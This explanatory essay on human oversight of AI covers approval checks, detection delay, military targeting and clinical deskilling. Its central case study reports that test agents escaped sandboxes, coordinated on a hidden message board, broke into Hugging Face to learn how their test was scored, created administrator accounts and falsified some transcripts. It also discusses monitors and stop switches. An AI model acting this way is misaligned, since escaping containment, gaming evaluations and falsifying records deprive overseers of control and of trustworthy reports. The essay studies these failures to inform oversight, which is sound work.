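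How much the check helps depends on what happens after it flags an action. In another part of Yan's experiment, an automated check referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If a check catches 89% of dangerous commands and people then approve 46% of what it catches, the two together stop only 48% of dangerous commands. Blocking every flagged action would stop the full 89%, but it would also block some safe actions that the user wanted.

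People who receive these escalations also face the problem of rare faults. Suppose ten of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. A check that misses 17% of them and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest will flag about eight dangerous actions and 40 safe ones. Five out of six flags would be false, and a programmer who has overruled the first dozen may not read the next. Because she has only 48 requests to read instead of 10,000, it would help to show her the combined effect of the agent's steps, as Hossain and colleagues did.

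The bank can combine these measures, since each covers a different failure. It could keep the agent away from customer accounts, review its plan, have an automated check block dangerous commands, and ask a person to approve only irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions it sampled from business customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 1,000 actions would take about nine hours, while reviewing only the eight irreversible ones would take less than five minutes. However, the estimate comes from Claude's judgement of single actions, and the approver would still need to know what had gone into each email.

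## Systems that act without approval

If Anthropic's estimate is right, a person who approves only irreversible actions leaves more than 99% of an agent's work unreviewed. The lending agent that pays for the caterer's van acts without any approval. The bank can still set limits beforehand, such as a maximum of 20,000 euros per loan. Once the agent is running, the bank can record its actions and search the records for signs of trouble. It can also stop the agent and repair the damage, but that depends on someone noticing a problem.

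### Detection delay

Detection delay is the time between a harmful action and its discovery. Suppose the lending agent makes 20 loans an hour, day and night, and pays one in 200 to the wrong person because it confuses customers who have the same name. The expected number of wrong loans before the bank finds the fault is:

wrong loans = loans per hour × share that are wrong × hours until discovery

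| Time until discovery | Loans made | Wrong loans | Money paid to the wrong people, at 20,000 euros a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 | 0.1 | 2,000 euros |
| 1 day | 480 | 2.4 | 48,000 euros |
| 9 days | 4,320 | 21.6 | 432,000 euros |
| 84 days | 40,320 | 201.6 | 4,032,000 euros |

The last two delays come from real incidents in 2026. Halving the agent's error rate would halve the loss, but finding the fault after one day instead of nine would cut the loss by 89%. This assumes that the errors share one cause, which the bank fixes as soon as it finds the fault. If each error had a different cause, faster discovery would help the bank recover its money but wouldn't prevent the next error.

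The bank could also hold each payment for 24 hours. If it found the fault within a day, it would lose nothing. If finding the fault took nine days, the hold would stop only the last day's loans, about two of the 22. Some harm happens too quickly for any of this to help. An agent that publishes customers' records does most of the damage in the first few minutes, so the bank has to make sure the agent has no way to publish them.

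### A test for one disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. Sánchez describes a trial of an AI system that tests for it without an eye specialist checking the result at the time. Among 900 people with diabetes, the system detected 87.2% of those with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it. Both figures met targets the researchers had set in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration.

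Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. The system will refer about 87 of those 100 to a specialist, along with 84 healthy people. The specialist will soon discover the false alarms. Nobody will examine the about 13 people the system wrongly cleared until their next test, which may be a year away. The clinic can accept that delay if the disease usually progresses slowly and the next test is likely to detect it. But if the system overlooks the same kind of damage every time, repeating the test won't help much.

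A trial of 900 people can support this kind of autonomy because the system does the same thing for each of them. It receives pictures of the eye and returns one of a few answers. The answer can be wrong, but the system cannot take other actions, such as sending an email or changing a prescription. The clinic still has to watch for changes, such as a new camera, that make its patients' pictures unlike those in the trial.

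An open-ended agent can do far more. If it chooses among ten tools at each of 20 steps, it has 10^20 possible sequences of actions, before counting what it types into each tool. Testing them all at a billion sequences a second would take about 3,000 years. In their 2026 paper on oversight, Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions and failures, and that most organisations can't afford to test behaviour thoroughly over many steps.

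Testers can instead test agents on a sample of tasks, as the retinopathy researchers tested a system on a sample of patients. But the results predict later behaviour only if later conditions resemble those of the test, and agents can change their own conditions. For example, testing one agent alone reveals little about how it will behave after it finds a thousand others.

### The attack on Hugging Face

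In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them off the internet, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. No person had told them to do this. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source on 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

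| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to the message board, but they advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
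| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert drew OpenAI's attention to agents inside its own network |
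| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |

OpenAI had its first warning more than six weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. The alert of 27 June is the most revealing, because staff investigated it, correctly traced it to the test and let the test continue. A faster alarm wouldn't have changed that decision. The leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

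Hugging Face had a similar difficulty. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security alerts with detecting the intrusion. But according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company had not raised the severity of its alerts as it should have, so nobody saw the whole attack while it was happening.

The number of actions made the attack hard to follow. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over just under 108 hours, or 163 an hour. The true rate was probably higher, because Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover. Volunteers who saw the fullest prompts in the study by Hossain and colleagues took 33 seconds to judge each action. At that pace, one person would have needed 161 hours without a break to judge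 them all. Most of the actions failed, and Hugging Face, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, explains that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful one.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside researchers, then examined the agents' own records. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face had inferred from its logs that the agents came to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' reasoning, which a victim's logs don't show, and concluded that the attack served mainly to find out how the test would be scored.

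Some of the tasks in the test may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents found the board, described the attack in their reasoning as unethical and refused to take part. A tester who watched only those agents, or only agents with solvable tasks, could have concluded that the model was safe.

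### The Medicare files

In another incident, on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, apparently without Medicare noticing. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives the timeline from documents released on 23 November. OpenAI had recorded the access internally by 12 August and emailed the Australian government on 10 September. Officials saw the email the next day.

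The government learned of the breach about 12 weeks after it happened. OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover it and at least another 29 to report it. Better monitoring could have shortened only the time to discovery. To report the breach sooner, the company needed a rule about whom to tell and how soon, which is partly a matter for law.

Earlier notice would have let the government close the gap sooner and check whether anyone else had used it, though it would not have undone the breach. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), OpenAI agreed that the breach might never have come to light without its email. The company had notified more than 100 organisations and was still reviewing 50 petabytes of data. The count of known incidents may therefore rise, and it depends heavily on how hard developers look and what they choose to report.

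Neither incident shows how often agents cause breaches, because nobody has published how many agents OpenAI ran in those months without one. The July agents also worked under reduced safeguards on a task that rewarded breaking into software, and a bank's lending agent would have less incentive to attack anyone. The incidents are much better evidence about detection. A leading developer with a large security staff and an interest in finding the problem took days to detect it in one case and weeks in the other.

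### The case against fully autonomous agents

More than a year before the attack, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025) that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They rank systems by how much control a person gives up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what a program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and in what order. At the top, it writes and runs new code outside limits people have set. They argue that the risks to people grow at each step, because a system with more control has more ways to do harm and people have fewer chances to prevent it. They add that systems that leave some control with a person can provide many of the benefits.

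They illustrate the value of that control with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the report against other warning systems and found that it was wrong. The example is persuasive for rare, catastrophic decisions where people have independent evidence to consult, but less so for frequent, routine ones, such as those of a programmer who receives 200 approval requests a day.

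One reply, based on this, is that an agent acting without approval can be safer than one supervised by a tired person. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did. That result supports replacing a person with a better check, but not removing checks altogether. The situation in July was closer to having no check, because OpenAI's automated reviewer was not running on those tests. When the company later applied the reviewer to a sample of the agents' records, it flagged most of the dangerous actions, although OpenAI calls that finding preliminary.

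Another reply is that developers can limit autonomy by task. The retinopathy system decides alone, and its trial is good evidence that it can. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues could accept this without dropping their argument, since a program that reads pictures of eyes doesn't write its own code. The two sides disagree about systems in between, such as a coding agent that writes and runs new code all day inside one project folder.

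The July incident creates a difficulty for both. OpenAI had confined its agents to sandboxes, so on paper they were not fully autonomous, but they became so when the confinement failed. A developer who promises never to build a fully autonomous agent can therefore break the promise without knowing it, and a developer who promises to limit an agent to one task has to show that the limits will hold even if the agent tries to get around them.

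Keeping a person in control doesn't guarantee safety either if overseeing agents wears people down, as the later paper by Mitchell and colleagues suggests. At most, the evidence supports a narrower restriction than a ban on development. An organisation shouldn't let an open-ended agent run unattended with access to something that nobody could repair, unless the agent's limits have survived serious attempts to break them.

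### Restricting what an agent can reach

Restricted access is the only one of these measures that works even when nobody is monitoring the system. If a lending agent can pay only into an account in the applicant's name, it can't send the money to a stranger, even if the bank takes a long time to notice a fault.

After the attack, OpenAI cut its research systems off from most of the internet and began adding separate barriers at several layers. Suppose an agent must pass three barriers, each of which stops nine attempts in ten. If the barriers fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. But if 700 agents make one attempt each, there is about a 50% chance that at least one succeeds, and in July the agents also shared what they learned. Barriers also tend to fail together when they depend on the same service. Removing a connection is safer than guarding it, but many agents need some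 connections to be useful.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI has therefore also tried to change how the agents behave. In its preliminary experiments, giving agents the instructions and software that customers use made them more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. At that rate, there would have been about seven attackers instead of 700, which might still have been enough to break in.

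### Monitoring sequences of actions

A monitor has to follow an agent over many steps, because a harmful sequence can consist of actions that each look harmless, as with the supplier invoices. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. A second model reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

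The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor raising an alert. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the work. At the rate of the Hugging Face attack, agents would complete about 163 actions in that hour, compared with some 35,000 over the attack's nine days. Under this rule, staff who are unsure are expected to pause the work, whereas on 27 June they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

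OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the company already knew about the incident when it improved its monitors, and it gives no figure for false alarms. If it ran 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 200, staff would get 100 false alarms. Clearing them would take 50 hours if each took the full half hour. Staff might soon start to dismiss alerts, as nurses do with false alarms for sepsis.

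A monitor also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. The changes were always small in scale and made it look as if the agent had run a different command. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its own monitors use. Even if those logs are intact, an investigator who gets only the transcripts can be misled. A bank could guard against this by comparing its agent's log with payment records that the agent can't edit.

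Reading the records takes preparation too. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days, but the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack code. It had to switch to a model running on its own computers, and it advises other organisations to have one ready.

### Stops and pauses

Constellation Research points out that an off-switch is useful only to somebody who knows the agent is doing harm. That person must also be able to find every copy. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with the family of models most responsible, but it found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. It is now building tools to stop every agent of a given type at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

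Stopping agents also doesn't undo the changes they have already made. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain control of an OpenAI service. Staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and rebuild whole systems. In a bank, the switch might stop the lending agent after it has signed the caterer's contract but before it has paid out her loan. Somebody then has to find the half-finished loans and complete or cancel each one, so the bank needs a list of them that doesn't depend on the agent.

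A longer pause gives an organisation time to fix the cause of a problem. OpenAI's first pause was too short. It stopped its cybersecurity tests on 5 July and resumed them on 7 July after fixing the weakness it had found, but agents got back onto the internet by another route the next day. After the attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of models intended for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security work.

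A pause in deployment alone would not have prevented the attack, because the model that did most of it was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Developers who want to pause before harm occurs have to pause their own tests too. They also need to decide on a condition for restarting before the delay becomes expensive. For the bank, the condition might be a week in which the agent proposes loans without paying them and the loan officer finds none that would have gone to the wrong person. At 480 loans a day, a fault affecting one loan in 200 would produce about 17 errors in that week, so a week without errors would be good evidence that the fault was gone.

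### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can check a developer's account of its own failure. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to models. The researchers' criticism of the first two sets of data led OpenAI to invite them back and share more.

The investigators' independence was limited. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report, though they say the text explains any removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not examine the early warnings in training or how OpenAI handled the incident, so they did not test the company's claim about its new monitoring. They also had too many transcripts to read and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.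 They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of their judgements about the report.

The evaluators arrived on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents, so they could correct the explanation of the incident but could not shorten the incident itself. To shorten an incident like this, an outsider would need to see serious alerts, such as the one on 27 June, while the agents were still running, and be able to ask why nobody had stopped the test.

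## Military targeting, from recommended targets to autonomous weapons

Nobody can undo an air strike, so armed forces usually want a person to approve it. But that person may have less than a minute to decide and may see only what the software shows.

Military systems cover much the same range as the bank's loan arrangements. Some software only recommends targets, and a person decides whether to attack them. Some air-defence systems identify and fire at incoming missiles by themselves, while a crew watches and can stop the system. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further approval.

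### One target, from phone record to strike

An army's software for finding fighters in a city might wrongly pick out a taxi driver who bought a second-hand phone from one of them.

| Step | What happens | What a person can check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sensors record the phone's calls and movements | Whether other sources agree with the phone data | Weeks, but for many thousands of phones |
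| Recommendation | A model compares the phone's history with those of known fighters and scores the driver 87 out of 100 | Usually only the cut-off score, which a commander chooses for everyone | None for this driver |
| Approval | An analyst sees his name, his score and a summary | Whether the summary makes sense | 45 seconds |
| Tracking | Another program reports that the phone has entered a house | Where the phone is, but not who is carrying it | Minutes |
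| Strike | A pilot receives the coordinates | Whether the building matches and who is visible outside | Seconds or minutes |

The times are illustrative, except for the 45 seconds. The Conversation's *Gaza war* cites a Bloomberg report that an operator can sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, the US military's targeting software, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds.

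Each step seems to confirm the one before, but they all depend on the phone. The analyst finds nothing wrong with the summary because the phone belonged to a fighter for most of its history. To find the error, she would need independent evidence, such as a video of the person who carries it now. The pilot can notice children outside the house, but he cannot tell that the man inside drives a taxi.

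If an analyst needs 20 minutes to find out whether a target's phone has changed hands, she can check 24 names in an eight-hour shift. If she instead approves 80 names an hour, she approves 640 in the same shift, and the army would need 27 analysts to check that many properly. A commander who assigns only one has in effect decided that most names won't be properly checked, even though a person still approves every strike.

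Commanders could spend the time that faster software saves on examining each target or on attacking more of them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes reports that Maven brought information to senior US commanders in minutes instead of hours or days during the war against Iran. The same reports credit the software with helping the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period.

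### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air-defence crews often cannot choose how long they take to decide. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission. The battery's crew had 60 seconds to decide whether it was a friendly aircraft or an Iraqi missile, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). A Patriot battery also shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died in the two incidents.

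The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated. Patriot had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. The electronic system meant to identify them as friendly performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The batteries also had weak links to other radars, so a crew could be "very much alone". The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software.

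Radar planes were tracking friendly aircraft and could in theory have told the batteries to hold their fire, according to MIT Technology Review, but this independent evidence didn't reach the crews. US Central Command explained the loss of the Tornado more narrowly, blaming a faulty transponder on the aircraft. It found that the battery's crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report*. Both explanations can be true. If the crew did follow procedures, a more careful crew would not have solved the problem.

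The board also noted that the protocol suited heavy missile attacks, while this war had nine missile engagements and 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, which is only one for every 20,500 of those flights but 18% of the eleven targets (nine missiles and two aircraft).

The board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with at least eight of the nine engagements succeeding. It therefore recommended giving operators more control over major actions rather than ending automation. It also called for better identification and safe return corridors for aircraft, because operators with more control would otherwise still be relying on the same misleading display.

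### The reports about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military was using a system called Lavender to find people to attack in Gaza. Meyer (2024) summarises the claims in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*. They came from unnamed intelligence officers, and Meyer's magazine, Fortune, could not verify them. Lavender had learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from photographs, phone data and social connections. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and at one point its list held as many as 37,000 names.

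Sources cited by Ynetnews said the military approved wide use of Lavender after finding it 90% accurate on a random sample. One officer said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (original report, quoted in Longreads, 2024).

If the 90% applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. Checking that a target is male would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a wrongly listed man. Twenty officers working ten hours a day could do this check for the whole list in about a day at 20 seconds a name, but a 20-minute review of each name would take them about two months.

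The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law, according to The Conversation. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think the claim that review took only seconds was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender instead reflected how confident commanders had to be in a target.

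Outsiders can't settle the disagreement about review time, but the accounts conflict less than they seem. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that targeting procedures probably differed between sectors and commanders, so an officer could have described his own unit accurately while other units took more care. Analysts may also have lacked time for the independent checks that the rules required. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence officer who had said the year before that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

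On either account, commanders made some of the most important decisions before any name reached an analyst. They chose how sure they had to be and, according to the unnamed sources, accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. More time for each approval would not have changed those decisions, and it would have helped less if the underlying data were poor. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the military's digital tools in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

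The Patriot crew had 60 seconds to decide because a real missile would have hit them. In Gaza, the officers said the time pressure came from their own commanders, who kept demanding more targets. An army may have only minutes to strike a man once it has located him, but it can spend days establishing who he is before it starts looking for him.

### Testing reliance under time pressure

Evidence from real operations is mostly secret or disputed, so researchers have turned to experiments. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

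In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The survey randomly attributed the advice to an AI system or a human analyst, and described the source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was also randomly right or wrong.

People with moderate experience, knowledge and familiarity with AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. After adjustment for other characteristics, they did so 25% of the time, compared with 20% for people with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

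However, these figures count all changes of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The 16% figure could equally mean that experienced people ignored good advice. Horowitz and Kahn do report that, among people who did badly in practice, those with more AI background used the AI's advice more accurately, which supports their interpretation. But few people scored near the top of the scale, and AI experience was not randomly assigned.

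Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. The adjusted figures for only the rounds with wrong advice were about 8% and 18%. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the source was well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), but testing made almost no difference to the public.

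The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make under-reliance a much bigger problem than over-reliance. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include rounds in which participants had already given the right answer and didn't need to change it to agree with the AI. The total of 516 rounds for cadets is close to the roughly 524 there would be if every easy round with AI advice were counted, whether or not the cadet disagreed with the advice.

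The difference between cadets and the public may come from military training, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets took part three years later and were already better at the task, getting 77% right in practice compared with the public's 52%, though the adjusted comparison accounts for practice scores. Both groups also did the task without lives at stake or a commander asking for 80 answers an hour.

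### Rules for human judgement and control

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. US officials have said that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. For example, a commander might exercise judgement by sending a well-tested weapon into an area where she expects only enemy ships.

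The directive also requires realistic testing and adequate training. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. Weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or mass attacks can be exempt from this review if operators supervise them and the weapons don't select people as targets. Patriot-like defences can therefore avoid a review that a drone built to hunt soldiers would need.

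Software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition, because a person selects the target. +972 says Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza. So a military could comply with strict rules on autonomous weapons while its analysts approve each strike in 20 seconds.

The standard of "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013, addresses this problem more directly. Its supporters define it in different ways, but they generally want the person to understand how the system works and where it fails, have enough information and time to judge the particular attack, be able to stop it, and be accountable for the result. The Patriot crews lacked the information, and the analyst with 45 seconds to judge the taxi driver would lack the time, so her approval would not count as control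 by this standard. Critics say the conditions are vague because nobody has agreed how much time or information is enough.

Training can help operators understand the system, but the benefit depends on what they learn. The army taught Patriot crews to trust their software, and the Defense Science Board wanted to change that. The cadets' results are encouraging, but training can't supply evidence that is missing from an analyst's screen.

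Like limits on what an AI agent can access, limits on a weapon's target types, area and duration don't depend on human monitoring. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended such limits since 2021, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Suppose a group of drones searches 100 square kilometres for missile launchers for six hours. If one civilian lorry passes through each square kilometre every hour, the drones would encounter 600 lorries. If they mistook one in 200 for a launcher, they would attack three on average. With a limit of ten square kilometres and one hour, they would encounter ten lorries, and the chance of attacking one would be about 5%. They would also find fewer launchers, so commanders have a reason to relax the limits.

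### Arguments over autonomy

The case for autonomy is strongest in defence against mass attack. If 20 missiles arrive within two minutes, a crew that approves every shot has six seconds for each. Autonomy also lets a drone continue its mission when the enemy jams the radio link it would otherwise need for human approval.

Supporters add that machines may make fewer mistakes than frightened people. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The example shows that human control can lead to deaths, but not that machines are generally better. In 2003, Patriot's software misclassified friendly aircraft as missiles.

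Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that identifying people is harder than identifying missiles. Few other objects fly like a ballistic missile, but a fighter can look like a civilian, and a soldier who was a lawful target a moment ago may now be surrendering. A software error can recur in every copy of a weapon. Weapons that respond to each other within seconds could escalate a clash before any leader can intervene. Many opponents also object in principle to letting a machine decide to kill.

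The need for speed justifies automatic defence of a ship under missile attack much better than it justifies automatic attacks on people in their homes, because the attacker usually chooses when to strike a home.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over who may set such limits reached the US courts. While negotiating a $200 million contract, Anthropic wanted to keep safeguards against the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected any limits set by a private contractor, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage.

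Anthropic sued on 9 March, arguing that AI models are not reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons and that the government was punishing it for its views. The government replied that it had acted because Anthropic refused contract terms, and that the company's restrictions could disable military systems during operations. District Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation in March and ruled in August that it was "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

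However, in a separate case about a different legal rule, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but it does not extend to the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

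The Pentagon is reasonably concerned that a model might refuse an order during an operation, and an elected government has a stronger claim than a company to decide how a country fights. But both rulings concern the government's treatment of a supplier, and only testing under realistic conditions could show whether current models are reliable enough to choose targets. A supplier's restriction is also a weak safeguard by itself, because the military can buy a model from another company.

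### Negotiations at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, without agreeing on a binding treaty. An expert group has been drafting a text that would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and restrict others. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block the text. Its mandate runs until the convention's review conference in November 2026. Many governments want a treaty, but the United States and Russia have maintained that the existing laws of war are sufficient.

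Under the May 2025 draft, states would "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", as Kahn and colleagues quote it. A US-led political declaration from 2023 similarly urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI. The declaration isn't binding. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, but Meyer reported in April 2024 that Israel, Russia and China had not signed.

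A binding treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from the outside whether a drone waits for human approval, and a software update could quickly remove that step.

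## Loss of skill and independent judgement

A rule that a person must approve a strike, a loan or a diagnosis achieves little if that person can no longer judge whether the decision is right. An experienced loan officer who has confirmed a system's recommendations for years may lose the ability to read accounts, which is called deskilling, while a trainee who joined after the bank installed the system may never learn to read them. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de-skilling to up-skilling*, call the second problem "never-skilling" and consider it the greater long-term threat to medical education. An officer who can still read accounts may also stop doing so and gradually adopt the system's standards for who deserves a loan.

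These effects need different remedies. Practice may restore the experienced officer's skill, but the trainee never learned it and needs teaching. Neither practice nor teaching would help an officer who has the skill but sees no reason to use it.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspected growths on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

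Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

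| Period | Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that over-reliance may be part of the reason. Doctors who expect the software to find growths may search less carefully, even when it is off.

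A before-and-after comparison cannot prove this, because anything else that changed at the same time could also have lowered detection. In January 2022 Poland suspended its screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have inspected each patient more quickly, but the study has no data on inspection times. The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more of them were men, which would raise it.

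The detection rate with AI on is another reason for caution. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same software raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If the doctors had lost only their ability to work without the software, detection with it on should have been about 34%, which is 20% above the original 28.4%. It was 25.3%, much closer to 20% above the new, lower rate. Whatever reduced detection therefore seems to have done so with the software on as well as off. The doctors may have become less attentive in general, but a heavier workload or patients with fewer adenomas would produce the same pattern.

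The detection rate also fell more among the five women doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the men, from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women account for about two-thirds of the lost detections. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why the best performers fell furthest, but it would lower the overall rate only if the whole group had done unusually well in the first period.

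Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warning against concluding that AI alone caused the fall in adenoma detection. Sánchez sees the study as a signal for further research. If the effect is real, it also complicates the evidence in favour of AI. In a trial that began after the software arrived, the software would appear to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, even though these centres had found adenomas more often before they had it.

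### What happened in Norway and Japan

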